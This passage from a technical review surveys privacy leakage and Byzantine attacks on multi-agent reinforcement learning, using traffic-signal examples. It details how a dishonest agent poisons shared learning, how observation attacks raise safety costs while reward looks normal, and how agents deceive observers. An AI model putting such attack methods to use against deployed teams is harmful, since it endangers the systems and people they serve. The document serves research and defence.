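The smoothness test worked much worse on another model, π0-fast, with a probability between 55% and 66%. An attacker who also had the demonstration's recorded actions could compare them directly with the model's, which raised the average to 97%. Leakage therefore depends on the model and on what the attacker already has. Someone who only watches the robot could not run either test, because both require feeding the demonstration's images to the model. These robots also learned by repeatedly copying about 200 demonstrations, which encourages memorisation.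 An agent that learns from rewards and constantly changing traffic may memorise less.

*Leaky Students* (2026) found a similar leak in language models that learn from a teacher model's feedback on their own answers. The attacker generates eight solutions to a maths problem, then compares how the target and eight reference models score them. The attacker could detect the leak even when generating the solutions without the reference answer. But the attacker must be able to score text with the target model, which requires more access than reading its answers.

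### Learning about the people an agent serves

A thermostat that adapts to a household can reveal when its occupants are asleep or out. Taherisadr, Stavroulakis and Elmalaki (2023), in *adaPARL*, measured this leak with an eavesdropper inside the cloud service that coordinates the home's devices. The sensor readings stay in the home, but the service must decrypt each thermostat setting to use it, so encryption doesn't keep the settings from the eavesdropper.

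One simulation covered three people over about 33 days, each sleeping, relaxing, doing housework or going out. The mutual information between a person's activity and the thermostat setting averaged 1.45 bits. If the four activities were equally common, identifying one would take 2 bits, so a setting would provide nearly three-quarters of the information needed, on average. An eavesdropper grouped similar settings without knowing the true activities. For one simulated person, the groups matched the activities 86% of the time. General knowledge of daily routines could then suggest which group corresponded to sleep.

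In the second test, 15 volunteers watched lectures. An agent used brain signals and questionnaires to judge whether each person was alert, tired or dizzy, and decided when to offer a break, change the content or switch virtual reality on or off. For the one participant whose results Taherisadr and colleagues plot, these actions revealed about 1.5 bits of information on the person's mental state.

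Model updates can expose similar facts. In *Communication-Efficient Private Federated Reinforcement Learning with Post-Quantum Authentication for Vehicular Networks* (Salehi, Aras and colleagues, 2026), a curious roadside server used unprotected updates to infer, with 91% accuracy, where vehicles had started their journeys.

### What decentralisation changes

Anyone on the street can see what a traffic signal does, so removing a server doesn't change how visible its actions are. Thermostat settings, however, can't be seen from outside the house. If the home's devices coordinated directly, the cloud eavesdropper could no longer see the settings, but any device that received them could.

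Team members may also see more than outside observers. In the actor-critic scheme by Zhang and colleagues, every agent observes the state of the whole system and all agents' actions, which are the data an observer needs for imitation and inverse reinforcement learning. A federated server receives neither states nor actions, so in this respect a curious member of a decentralised team is better placed than a curious server.

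A teammate's private reward may still be hard to recover. Agents in this scheme learn to maximise the team's average reward, so their joint behaviour reflects the average. Suppose two controllers, A and B, each subtract a different number of points for every delayed bus. If A works out that the average penalty is 3 points, and its own is 1, then B's must be 5. In a team of five, the same calculation would give A only the total of the other four penalties. To work out the average in points, A would also need a way to set the scale, since behaviour reveals only relative rewards. Agents that pursued their own rewards would expose them more directly.

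There is little experimental evidence on what observed behaviour reveals in decentralised teams. Inkawhich, Pan, Peng, Taherisadr and their respective colleagues all studied agents acting alone. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing such a team, but a central planner chose the agents' joint policy, and the observer was outside the team.

### The cost of hiding behaviour

The simplest defence is to act randomly some of the time. When Taherisadr and colleagues replaced half of the thermostat's settings with random ones, the eavesdropper's accuracy fell from 86% to 65%, but the occupants were uncomfortable more often.

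Their alternative, adaPARL, reduces the agent's reward when its actions reveal too much. Once the mutual information *I* reaches a limit, the agent receives

(1 − ζ) × (its usual reward) − ζ*I*

where ζ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of privacy. The limit adapts to each person, because the leak grows faster for people with regular routines. For the same simulated person, adaPARL cut the eavesdropper's accuracy to 50%.

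In the lecture test, the penalty reduced the eavesdropper's accuracy in predicting a volunteer's mental state to 44% on average, while quiz performance fell by 15%. With random actions, performance fell by 20% and the eavesdropper was still 80% accurate. This comparison is approximate because most of the figures for random actions are estimates from recorded sessions. The penalty also covers only the link between each action and the person's state at that moment, and Taherisadr and colleagues acknowledge, when discussing earlier work, that an observer can learn more from a whole sequence.

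Robots can tolerate less randomness in their actions because they need precise movements. Peng and colleagues found that adding noise to a robot's actions, or rounding them, reduced leakage but made the robot much worse at its tasks. Randomly switching off parts of the network worked better. The robot completed 67% of its tasks, compared with about 70% normally, and an attacker's chance of ranking a single training step above a new one fell from about 92% to 72%.

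Deception reduced the team's reward much less in Kim and colleagues' simulation. One version rewards the agents for behaving differently from their best policy, so that the observer draws a wrong conclusion. At one setting, the observer never chose the important agent in 100 runs, and the team kept 98% of its reward. At a stronger setting, the observer found the important agent in 42 of 100 runs, so more deception was not always better. In another version, the agents imitate a pattern that points to a particular decoy. The observer chose that decoy every time, and the team kept more than 99.9% of its reward.

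The deception reduced the team's reward only slightly, probably in part because the decoys' behaviour had little effect on that reward. Every controller on the five-junction road has real traffic to serve, so misleading behaviour would delay someone. Kim and colleagues also did not study observers who expect deception, leaving that to future work.

Agents can disguise their learning as well as their actions. *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2024) describes a learner that pays others for gradients and mixes real requests with decoys. An eavesdropper can sort the requests into two series but doesn't know which is real, so it judges by how much the learner spends on each. If 60% of the spending goes to decoys, the eavesdropper gives the real series a 40% chance of being the real one. Each decoy uses up one of a fixed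 number of requests, so the learner sends decoys when it has few learning steps left and real requests when it has many. The method assumes that the eavesdropper never sees the replies.

Both kinds of deception are harder to use against teammates. Kim and colleagues' agents follow a joint plan, and a decentralised team would have to agree on one by exchanging messages. A curious member that helped make the plan would know which behaviour was false.

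## How one dishonest agent steers shared learning, and how far filtering stops it

A dishonest agent can decide what the whole team learns by leaving out one step of the protocol. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) proves this for the actor-critic scheme of Zhang and colleagues. If one agent learns from its own rewards and sends out the results, but never averages in what it receives, all the others end up pursuing its objective instead of the team's.

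Researchers have since looked for rules that let honest agents filter out false messages as well as an honest server could.

### How agents learn to serve the team

In the version of the scheme that Figura and colleagues attacked, agents share the parameters of both the critic and a model of the team's average reward.

The error that corrects the critic, called the *temporal-difference error*, discounts future reward by γ instead of subtracting a running average:

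critic error = own reward + γ × (value predicted for the new state) − (value predicted for the old state)

The agent also moves its reward model towards the reward it just received. Averaging with neighbours then mixes every agent's rewards into both sets of parameters.

The agent updates its policy with a different error, in which the estimated team reward replaces its own:

policy error = estimated team reward + γ × (value predicted for the new state) − (value predicted for the old state)

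Suppose controller C receives a reward of −6 after holding back its own traffic to clear a queue at D. Its critic predicted −40 both before and after the step, and γ is 0.9. The critic error is −6 − 36 + 40 = −2, so the step went worse for C than expected. If the reward model estimates the team's average reward at −3, the policy error is −3 − 36 + 40 = +1, and C becomes more likely to do the same again. In this way, the scheme leads agents to make sacrifices for the team. But C's own reward then affects its policy only through parameters it shares with others, so anyone who controls those parameters controls C's behaviour.

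### An agent that never averages

Suppose five agents are all linked to one another. Four are honest and hold 0, 4, 8 and 12 for some shared parameter, with a mean of 6. The fifth ignores what it receives and always sends 100. The honest agents give all five numbers equal weight.

After one round, every honest agent holds (0 + 4 + 8 + 12 + 100) / 5 = 24.8, and after the next, (4 × 24.8 + 100) / 5 = 39.84. The fifth agent has only 20% of the weight in any one round, but it is the only one that never changes its value. Each round therefore removes 20% of the remaining gap to 100, and the honest agents approach that value.

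This attack is slower than the state-override attack described earlier, but the attacker doesn't need to know what the other agents are sending or to tell different agents different things.

Figura and colleagues analysed an attack in which the dishonest agent's parameters change as it learns from its own rewards. They proved that the honest agents' critics and reward models converge to the ones the attacker would have learned alone. The honest agents' rewards have no effect on the final result because the proof assumes that the learning rate shrinks towards zero while averaging continues at full strength. With a learning rate fixed at 0.01, five fully linked agents estimating a single average reward would still give the attacker's reward over 96% of the weight.

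The attacker can also invent its rewards. A dishonest controller at B could reward itself whenever traffic from one side road got a green light, and the other four controllers would learn to favour that traffic. The proof covers a single attacker with a fixed objective, and it applies to agents that use *linear function approximation*, meaning their predictions are weighted sums of known features.

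Figura and colleagues also simulated the attack with neural networks, which the proof does not cover. Five fully linked agents moved around a 6 × 6 grid, each losing points for distance from its own target and for collisions. After 200 training episodes without an attacker, all five reached their targets. When one agent skipped the averaging, only that agent reached its target. The attacker's reward depended on the others only through collisions, so agents that had learned to maximise that reward had no reason to go to their own targets.

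### Discarding extreme values

The obvious defence is to ignore values that look too high or too low. *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Figura, Lin and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule from earlier work on distributed control. If up to *F* agents may be dishonest, each agent discards the *F* highest values above its own and the *F* lowest below it, then averages the rest with its own value.

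With *F* = 1, the agent holding 0 discards 100 and has no lower value to discard, so it averages 0, 4, 8 and 12 to get 6. The other three discard both 100 and 0, and average 4, 8 and 12 to get 8.

| Round | Honest agents, plain averaging | Honest agents, discarding extremes |
|---|---|---|
| **Start** | 0, 4, 8, 12 | 0, 4, 8, 12 |
| **1** | 24.8 each | 6, 8, 8, 8 |
| **2** | 39.84 each | 7.5, 8, 8, 8 |
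| **3** | 51.87 each | 7.875, 8, 8, 8 |
| **Eventually** | 100 each | 8 each |

The filter keeps the result between 0 and 12, the lowest and highest honest values, but the agents settle at 8 instead of the honest mean of 6. The attacker removed the influence of the agent holding 0, because three of the honest agents discarded 0 along with 100.

A smaller lie does slightly more damage. If the attacker sends 12 in the first round and then matches the highest honest value in every later round, some honest agents keep the attacker's number, and the team settles at about 8.4. A value of 12 would also be much harder to notice than 100.

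The filter can distort the result even when every agent is honest. Suppose four controllers hold 0 and the fifth, at a junction with a problem, holds 10. The four discard the 10 and stay at 0. The fifth discards one of the zeros and moves to 2.5, then to 0.625, and eventually to 0. The true mean was 2, but the team settles on 0 and misses the problem at the fifth controller's junction.

### Why no filter can recover the honest average

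*On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (Hairi, Fang and colleagues, 2024) proves that when agents with different rewards evaluate a fixed policy, no algorithm can always recover the honest agents' average reward if even one agent may be dishonest. This holds even if every agent is linked to every other.

Suppose five agents always receive rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The honest agents' average reward is 3.5 if the first agent is dishonest and 2.5 if the fifth is. In both cases, the dishonest agent follows the protocol. The middle three agents therefore receive identical messages and must reach the same answer, which will be wrong in at least one case.

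The dishonest agent in this argument does no harm, but the problem arises because the team cannot identify it and so cannot exclude it. Aiming for the average of all five agents would avoid this problem, but a dishonest agent could then invent a reward and behave consistently with it.

Hairi and colleagues also considered the easier goal of reaching some weighted average of the honest agents' rewards. They proved that no algorithm can guarantee every honest agent a nonzero weight. If up to *f* agents may be dishonest, the most an algorithm can guarantee is that all but *f* of the honest agents have nonzero weight.

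To see why, suppose the rewards are 1, 2, 2, 2 and 5. If the fifth agent is dishonest, any weighted average of the honest rewards lies between 1 and 2. If the first is dishonest, it lies between 2 and 5. The middle agents can't tell which case they are in, so the only safe answer is 2, the one value in both ranges. But if the fifth agent was dishonest, an answer of 2 gives no weight to the honest agent whose reward was 1. The filter in the earlier example reached this limit, since its answer of 8 was the mean of 4, 8 and 12.

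This limit matters most when agents' rewards differ. *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Ye, Figura and colleagues, 2024) shows that honest agents can recover the correct parameters if they all receive the same reward. Five junctions with different queues do not meet this condition. A filter is most likely to exclude the controller whose traffic is least like the others'.

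### Trimming many parameters at once

A real critic has many parameters, and the usual method filters each of them separately. A *trimmed mean* discards the *F* highest and *F* lowest values of each parameter, then averages the rest.

Hairi and colleagues tested filtering rules on ten simulated agents that moved at random in a navigation task. Two of the agents were dishonest and sent either random parameters or ones designed to defeat particular defences. The trimmed mean did best overall. Under an attack designed to exploit trimming, its prediction error was comparable to that of plain averaging with no attacker. Another rule, Krum, selects the received set of parameters that is closest to its neighbours among the other sets. It kept the honest agents in agreement, but their predictions were poor.

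The theory behind the trimmed mean is much weaker than these results. Hairi and colleagues proved only that honest agents with a single-parameter critic will come to agree, and the value they agree on may keep changing. The critics in the experiment had 40 parameters, so the proof doesn't cover them.

Figura and colleagues show how an attacker can exploit the separate treatment of each parameter. Their example can be put in terms of traffic. Three honest controllers and one dishonest controller, all linked, model the team's reward with two numbers:

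estimated reward = intercept + slope × *s*

where *s* is 0 in light traffic and 1 in heavy traffic, and each occurs half the time. The honest controllers' rewards are 1, 2 and 3 in light traffic, and −3, −2 and −1 in heavy traffic. The correct intercept is therefore 2 and the correct slope is −4. The attacker always sends an intercept of 5 and a slope of −10.

Both numbers are extreme, so the trimmed mean discards them. But it also discards the lowest honest intercept and the highest honest slope, which leaves the intercept too high and the slope too low. In heavy traffic the two errors partly cancel, so learning from rewards doesn't fully correct them. With small learning steps, the estimate for heavy traffic settles at −2.5, fairly close to the true −2. The estimate for light traffic settles at 3.5, although the true average is 2 and no honest controller ever receives more than 3.

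### Reducing each message to one number

To prevent this, Figura and colleagues developed a method that filters the error behind each message instead of its individual parameters. All the agents use the same features, so a neighbour's latest learning step can only have moved its parameters in one known direction. The receiving agent estimates the neighbour's error as

ε = φ · (received parameters − own parameters) / (α‖φ‖²)

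where φ is the list of features for the current state, α is the learning rate and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The agent discards extreme values of ε, averages the rest and uses that average as the error for its own learning step.

Suppose traffic is heavy, so both features are 1, and α is 0.1. An agent with an intercept of 2 and a slope of −4 receives 2.1 and −3.9 from a neighbour that began the step with the same parameters. The changes add up to 0.2, and dividing by 0.1 × 2 gives an error of 1, so the neighbour's reward was 1 higher than the predicted −2. The attacker's message of 5 and −10 gives an error of (3 − 6) / 0.2 = −15, so the filter discards the message.

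The attacker can no longer push the two parameters in opposite directions within a single message. If the agents apply a simple trimmed mean to these errors, the estimates settle at 2.5 for light traffic and −2.5 for heavy traffic. Both are still wrong but within the range of the honest rewards.

In simulations, Figura and colleagues tested the method on five agents in the 6 × 6 grid task. One agent skipped the averaging, sent constant parameters, or tried to minimise the others' rewards. Without filtering, the honest agents performed poorly under every attack, and under the last they learned policies that reduced their own rewards. With filtering, they learned near-optimal policies. Ye and colleagues repeated some of these attacks on a 10 × 10 grid and compared the method with trimmed means. Against an attacker that tried to minimise the others' rewards, agents using trimmed means overestimated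 the team's reward and learned worse policies.

Ye and colleagues proved that the honest agents' policies end up within some distance of a policy that their learning method cannot improve by small changes. But the distance may be large, and in the worst case the proof rules out none of the policies the agents could have learned. The proof also assumes that the dishonest agents' own policies eventually stop changing, although the attackers in the simulations did not have to meet this condition. Filtering messages does not stop dishonest agents from taking harmful actions in the shared environment.

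Guaranteeing a better result for many parameters together takes many reliable agents. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work on agents that try to agree on the average of a fixed list of numbers. In that setting, removing the effect of dishonest agents requires the number of reliable agents to grow in proportion to the number of dishonest ones multiplied by the length of the list. A neural network with thousands of parameters would therefore need thousands of agents.

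### Which networks leave enough messages to average

Filtering also requires many more links than plain averaging. Suppose five honest controllers on the line A–B–C–D–E hold 10, 4, 7, 1 and 13, and each discards the highest value it hears above its own and the lowest below. A hears only B's 4, so it discards that and stays at 10. E hears only D's 1, discards it and stays at 13. B, C and D end up at 5.5, so the five controllers never agree.

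*Robustness* is the standard condition for preventing two groups of agents from settling on different values and ignoring each other. A graph is *r*-robust if, for any two groups with no members in common, at least one contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside its own group. An agent may discard up to 2*F* messages, so if it has 2*F* + 1 neighbours outside its group, it must keep at least one of their messages. A (2*F* + 1)-robust graph therefore prevents such a split.

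The graph must be 3-robust to tolerate one dishonest agent, but the five-controller line is only 1-robust. If every pair of *n* agents is linked, the graph's robustness is *n*/2, rounded up. Five fully linked agents therefore just meet the condition for one dishonest member, and tolerating two would take nine.

It is hard to check whether a large network meets this condition. Lee and Panagou (2026), in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, cite a proof that the problem is *coNP-complete*. Two groups that break the rule are enough to show that a graph is not robust, and they can be checked quickly, but showing that a graph is robust requires ruling out every possible pair of groups. Each agent can be in one group, in the other, or in neither, so there are about 3ⁿ combinations for n agents. For 10 agents that is 59,049, and for 50 it is roughly 7 × 10²³. No fast method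 is known for this problem, and "complete" means that finding one would also give a fast method for every other problem whose "no" answers are easy to check.

Lee and Panagou argue that this makes robustness impractical as a basis for designing large or changing networks. That may overstate the problem, because a designer can choose a type of graph that is already known to be robust. Ye and colleagues point out that large random networks become robust once each pair of agents is linked with a probability above

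(ln *n* + (*r* − 1) ln ln *n*) / *n*

For 1,000 agents and *r* = 3, this gives about 11 neighbours each, though the result is exact only in the limit of very large networks. The difficulty of checking is more serious for anyone who has to certify an existing network, such as signals wired along a city's streets.

### Comparing copies instead of discarding extremes

Trimming filters messages by their content, so it can't distinguish a lie from an honest but unusual value. It also makes influence uneven. In the five-agent example, the agent holding 0 used the value 12, but the agent holding 12 discarded the 0. With one-way influence like this, averaging no longer preserves the total of the agents' values, and the team drifts away from the true mean.

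Lee and Panagou avoid both problems by having agents compare several copies of the same message. Their *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) introduced the idea for Q-learning, in which agents keep a table of the value of each action in each state. Their later paper, from the same year, applies it to actor-critic learning.

Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which then relay them to their own neighbours. An agent may receive one copy directly and others through the neighbours it shares with the sender. It accepts the most common version if enough copies match, and ignores the sender for that round if too few do.

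The method assumes that every agent is honest and guards only against Byzantine edge attacks. In the actor-critic version, the attacker can interfere with at most *F* transmissions at each learning step.

The graph condition, called *(r, r′)-redundancy*, is based on the number of routes between each pair of agents, where a route is either a direct link or a path through one shared neighbour. Every pair must have either at least *r* routes or at most *r′*. The pairs with at least *r* routes must also connect the whole team, so that a chain of such pairs joins any two agents.

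Agents can withstand one altered transmission with *r* = 3 and *r′* = 0 if they accept a value when they have two matching copies. A four-step proof shows that this works.

1. If two agents have three or more routes between them, the attacker can spoil only one copy. At least two true copies arrive in each direction, so both agents accept each other's values.
2. A false value arrives in only one copy, so nobody accepts it.
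3. If two agents have no route between them, the attacker can forge only one copy, which isn't enough for either agent to accept.
4. The agents therefore exchange the same values as they would without an attack, and the existing proof that unattacked agents converge still applies.

The condition rules out pairs with one or two routes because the attacker could make their exchange one-sided. With two routes, for example, it could corrupt one copy of B's message to C and leave C's message to B unchanged. B would then accept C's value, but C would reject B's.

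Lee and Panagou proved that agents' critics and reward models converge to the same limits as they would without an attack. The policies converge to a result that an unattacked team could also reach, which may be a local optimum rather than the best policy overall. The proof covers linear function approximation and holds however the attacker chooses its targets or changes its methods over time, provided it never exceeds *F* transmissions.

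### Checking and building a redundant network

Redundancy is much easier to check than robustness. A computer writes the graph as a table, or matrix, with a 1 for each linked pair of agents and a 0 for every other pair. Squaring the matrix counts the neighbours each pair shares, and adding the original matrix includes direct links, which gives the number of routes between each pair. The computer then checks whether every count is high enough or low enough, and whether the pairs with enough routes connect the whole team. The work grows with the cube of the number of agents, which is 125,000 for 50 agents.

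On the five-controller line, neighbouring controllers share no neighbours, so their direct link is the only route between them. The line therefore can't withstand even one altered transmission, and the city would have to add links.

Lee and Panagou give a simple way to build a suitable network. A core of *r* agents link to every other agent, and the remaining agents need no other links. The table applies this design to ten agents, which can have at most 45 links.

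| Method | Interference it withstands | Routes required | Links used |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Actor-critic** | 1 transmission per learning step | 3 | 24 |
| **Actor-critic** | 2 transmissions per learning step | 5 | 35 |
| **Q-learning** | 1 link in each round of messages | 7 | 42 |

The Q-learning version needs more routes because its attacker is stronger. The attacker can alter messages in both directions on a link, and can do so again when agents relay what they received. An agent may therefore receive three false copies of one value, so it must wait for four copies that match, and it needs seven routes to guarantee them.

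The recipe makes the network more centralised, because each core agent receives every other agent's parameters directly, as a federated server would. Relaying also exposes parameters to agents two links away and adds traffic. Lee and Panagou note that the number of values an agent relays can grow with the square of its number of neighbours. An agent with nine neighbours might send nine messages in the first round and about 81 in the second.

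### Tests against altered messages

Lee and Panagou tested the Q-learning method on ten robots that had to complete six tasks in order, choosing a pair of robots for each. Costs varied by robot and task. In each round of communication, the attacker picked a random link and replaced the messages on it with a value of 10,000. Robots using the new method chose the best pair for all six tasks. Robots using an earlier defence that discards extreme values chose the wrong pair for four of them.

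The earlier defence failed even though 10,000 is clearly extreme, probably because each assignment imposed costs only on the robots involved, while the others recorded a cost of 0. The real costs were therefore unusual, and a filter would tend to discard them, as it did with the controller holding 10.

In the test of the actor-critic version, ten simulated robots learned to form a circle around a landmark, using neural networks instead of the linear predictions that the proof requires. The attacker added an offset below 1 to the parameters on one or two links to a particular robot. Lee and Panagou trained each method for 10,000 episodes and repeated the training five times. Teams using their method earned about as much reward as an unattacked team. Teams using trimmed means or the method by Ye and colleagues earned visibly less.

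The networks in this test met the robustness condition that Ye and colleagues' method requires, so the comparison was fair in that respect. But the attack was the kind Lee and Panagou designed their method to stop, and the other methods also have to allow for dishonest agents. Neither paper tested the new method against a dishonest agent.

### When an agent is lying

The five-agent example shows how much depends on the assumption that agents are honest. Suppose first that all five are honest and hold 0, 4, 8, 12 and 6. An attacker changes the 8 to 100 in a message to the agent holding 0. That agent receives one copy of 100 directly and three copies of 8 through the other agents, so it uses the 8. All five agents reach the correct mean of 6.

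Now suppose the fifth agent is dishonest and sends 100 to everyone. Each honest agent receives 100 directly, and the other three honest agents relay it unchanged. All four copies match, so they all accept it. The honest agents move to 24.8, then 39.84, and approach 100, exactly as they did with no defence.

Lee and Panagou state this assumption explicitly. They chose an attacker they describe as "slightly weaker" because exact learning is generally impossible with dishonest agents. In this example, however, that change takes the team from no protection to full protection. Their result answers a different question from Hairi and colleagues' proof and does not contradict it, because a team whose agents are all honest never has to decide whose reward to leave out.

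The assumption also makes ordinary cryptography an alternative to the method. If agents signed their messages, a recipient could detect any alteration without extra copies, on a network with far fewer links. An attacker could still block signed messages, and relaying would help those messages get through. Redundancy may also suit simple devices that can't manage cryptographic keys. But for most teams, signatures would be a more efficient way to stop an outsider from changing parameters.

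### What a trusted server changes

In Byzantine-resilient federated reinforcement learning, a server does the filtering and sends every agent the same result. Honest agents therefore cannot diverge from one another, and the communication graph doesn't have to be robust.

Filtering is also usually easier in federated learning. Hairi and colleagues explain that federated agents typically learn separate copies of the same task, and one agent's actions don't affect the others. Honest updates should therefore be similar, so a false one stands out and discarding an honest one loses little. Controllers on a shared road don't have this advantage, because their actions affect one another.

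The impossibility result still applies with a trusted server if the agents' rewards differ. A server that received rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 would be no better able than the agents to identify which one to exclude. If it applied a trimmed mean to 0, 4, 8, 12 and 100, it would return 8, the same answer that the fully linked honest agents reached without a server. In this example, agents on a dense network can therefore filter about as well as an honest server. Agents on the five-controller line can't, because local filtering leaves A and E learning alone, whereas a server could combine all five controllers' values.

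## Deployed teams with a compromised member

Once a team has finished training, its members stop averaging parameters, so a dishonest agent can no longer corrupt what the others learn. It can still harm the team through its actions and the messages it sends. An outsider can do similar harm by changing what an honest member observes. If an attacker took over C after the five traffic controllers had finished learning, C would still control which cars reached B and D, and a filter on parameters would not help because the controllers would no longer be exchanging them.

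### Threats to one agent and threats to a team

Some of these attacks also work against a single agent. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) studies an attacker who changes what the agent observes, does or receives as a reward. It shows that finding the most damaging stealthy attack is itself a reinforcement-learning problem, which the attacker can solve with standard methods.

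In a team, it also matters whether one controller decides for everyone or each agent decides for itself.

| What the attacker changes | One agent alone | Team run by one controller | Agents that decide separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Observations** | The agent acts on false readings | The controller can compare readings from every junction | Each agent can compare only its own readings and what others tell it |
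| **Actions** | The agent does something it did not choose | One member disobeys the controller | One member misbehaves, and others may be misled by its behaviour |
| **Messages** | There are none | Reports to the controller, or its orders | Anything agents tell one another |
| **The decision-maker** | Controls one agent | Controls every agent | Controls only the captured agent |

Deciding separately limits the damage from one captured decision-maker, but it leaves each agent with less information for spotting a false reading.

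### Why filtering cannot undo an action

Suppose C sends 20 cars towards D, where there is room for only 10. D can discard every message from C, but the cars will still block the junction. Sun and Wang (2026), in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, argue that message filters are not enough for a deployed team, because a harmful action changes the shared environment before anyone can reject it.

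They model the problem as a Byzantine team decision process, in which each step goes as follows.

1. A central planner observes the state of the whole system and announces an action for every agent.
2. The compromised agents see the plan and may replace their own actions, but not anyone else's.
3. The actions take effect, and the planner sees the reward and the new state. It does not see which agents disobeyed or what they did.

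The same agents remain compromised throughout, and the planner never learns which they are.

The team's best defence depends on whether the attacker sees its plan before acting. Suppose the team must send an ambulance along one of two routes, and a compromised member can block either. If the attacker sees the plan first, it can always block the chosen route, so choosing at random doesn't help. If the attacker must act before seeing the plan, a random choice gets the ambulance through half the time, while a predictable choice can fail every time. Sun and Wang proved that a team never needs to randomise against an attacker who sees the plan, but may need to against one who doesn't.

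A policy's *security value* is the reward it would earn if the compromised agents did as much harm as they could. *Security regret* is the total, over all episodes, of how far the planner's policies fall short of the best possible security value. Suppose the best possible value is 80 and the planner chooses a policy with a value of 50, but the attacker holds back and the team earns 75. The planner observes only the 75. The security regret for that episode is 30, of which 5 is the difference between the best possible value and what the team earned, and 25 is the *response gap*, the further damage the attacker could have done.

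Sun and Wang designed a learning method whose expected security regret is at most the expected response gap plus a term that grows, apart from logarithmic factors, as

H²S√(AK)

where H is the number of steps in an episode, S the number of states, A the number of joint actions and K the number of episodes. Quadrupling the number of episodes roughly halves this term's average per episode. But A counts every combination of the agents' actions, so five controllers with four phases each have 1,024 joint actions, and ten have more than a million.

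The guarantee is far from practical. Its full formula includes a factor of 114, and for two controllers with two phases each, ten states and ten steps per episode, the regret bound only drops below the largest possible regret after about 84 billion episodes. The method might learn much faster than that, but the work is purely theoretical. The method also relies on a planning step for which Sun and Wang give no fast algorithm.

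### Why a good record does not prove security

The formula includes the response gap because no learning method can eliminate it. Suppose an honest controller, A, knows that controller B is compromised. In each episode, A either holds or releases its traffic, and B shows one of two phases. In every episode so far, B has shown the first phase and the team has earned the full reward of 1, whatever A did.

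On one possible road, B's second phase would cause gridlock if A released its traffic but do no harm if A held it, and on another the reverse is true. A can't tell which road it is on, because B never shows the second phase. However A chooses, on at least one of the two roads it will make the insecure choice in half or more of the episodes on average. On that road, its security regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, even though the team has never lost any reward.

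Sun and Wang proved a result of this form, and concluded that public feedback alone cannot certify a team's security if the attacker can hold back. An attacker who always does the most harm possible is easier to learn from, because the response gap is then zero. In this example, the missing fact is what the second phase would do, which a reliable traffic model could supply but a camera on B's lights could not.

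Sun and Wang assume a centralised policy, so their learning guarantee doesn't cover controllers that decide separately. Their impossibility result also applies to such controllers, because a central planner with the same feedback could do anything separate controllers could.

### Normal rewards can hide rising danger

A team that monitors only its productivity may miss an attack that makes it less safe. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes such an attack on teams trained to keep a *safety cost*, a running total of penalties for unsafe behaviour, below a limit. The attack makes small changes to the team's observations, which make the team less safe but no less productive.

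The table shows results for six agents sharing a simulated robot-hand task, with three of them compromised.

| Training method | Reward before attack | Reward under attack | Safety cost before attack | Safety cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MACPO** | 526 | 538 | 66.1 | 129.8 |
| **MAPPO-Lag** | 619 | 627 | 0.0 | 21.4 |
| **WCMASAC** | 633 | 635 | 7.2 | 26.3 |
| **HASAC-Lag** | 543 | 552 | 26.9 | 46.8 |

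Average reward rose slightly in every case, which can happen when safety limits have been stopping agents from taking risks that increase reward. An operator who monitored only reward would see nothing wrong.

Random changes of the same size raised the MACPO team's safety cost almost as much, to 128.8, but they also cut its reward to 497, so the planned attack was easier to hide. Random changes did not raise the MAPPO-Lag team's safety cost at all, so planning made the attack on that team much more harmful.

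The attacker chooses actions for the compromised agents that would be unsafe even after honest agents tried to compensate, then alters the observations to induce those actions. The paper proves an upper limit on the safety cost added at each step. This limit grows with the square of the number of compromised agents, so going from one to three raises it ninefold. In the robot-hand tests, the measured increase in safety cost grew only by a factor of 1.6 to 3.2.

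The attacker needs to know the agents' policies, their critics and the state of the whole system. All the tests were in simulators of robots and road vehicles. Computing the attack took about 0.6 seconds per step, which would be fast enough for a traffic signal but probably too slow for a physical robot hand.

As a defence, the paper suggests comparing predicted and actual safety costs and looking for cases where the cost rises while the reward stays normal, but it did not test this. The operator would also need a record of actual safety cost that the attacker could not alter.

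### Which message, victim and moment matter most

Attackers can also mislead a deployed team by altering its messages, and they are harder to detect if they alter only a few. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) studies an attacker who knows the agents' policies and alters some of the messages reaching one agent at a time. The attacker decides which messages to alter, which agent to target and when by estimating how strongly a small change would push that agent towards a worse action.

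The attack was tested in five simple simulated games. In the largest, up to 20 vehicles had to avoid colliding at four junctions by choosing when to stop or go. When vehicles shared everything they observed, there were 0.14 collisions per episode without an attack and 18 when the attacker altered messages in about half the steps.

Changing an agent's action doesn't necessarily cause harm. A rival method changed the victim's action every time it attacked, yet collisions rose only to 0.16. Since these vehicles can only stop or go, the method was probably attacking them when either choice was safe. In this game, altering randomly chosen messages did about as much damage as altering deliberately chosen ones. The choice of messages mattered more in a game where agents hunt moving prey. The team earned 35.6 without attacks, and attacks in about three-quarters of the steps cut this to 20.8 with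 randomly chosen messages and 17.1 with deliberately chosen ones.

Standen and colleagues report that the attack matched or beat every other method in 15 of the 30 scenarios, with an average improvement of 42% over the other methods in those 15. Some attacks helped the team, which contradicts the study's assumption that the agents were well trained.

Agents that had learned to communicate with four short messages were much harder to exploit. In the large junction game, no attack raised their collisions above 0.67 per episode, compared with 0.16 without an attack. When nobody was attacking, they also earned slightly more reward there than agents that shared their observations, but less than half as much in a navigation game.

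The attacker in these tests could send values other than the four permitted messages. Each message was a pair of numbers, such as (1, 1) or (1, −1), and the attacker could move it by a distance of at most 1. The permitted messages were at least 2 apart, so a recipient that rounded to the nearest one would undo almost every change. Rounding would not stop a compromised sender from choosing a permitted message that was false.

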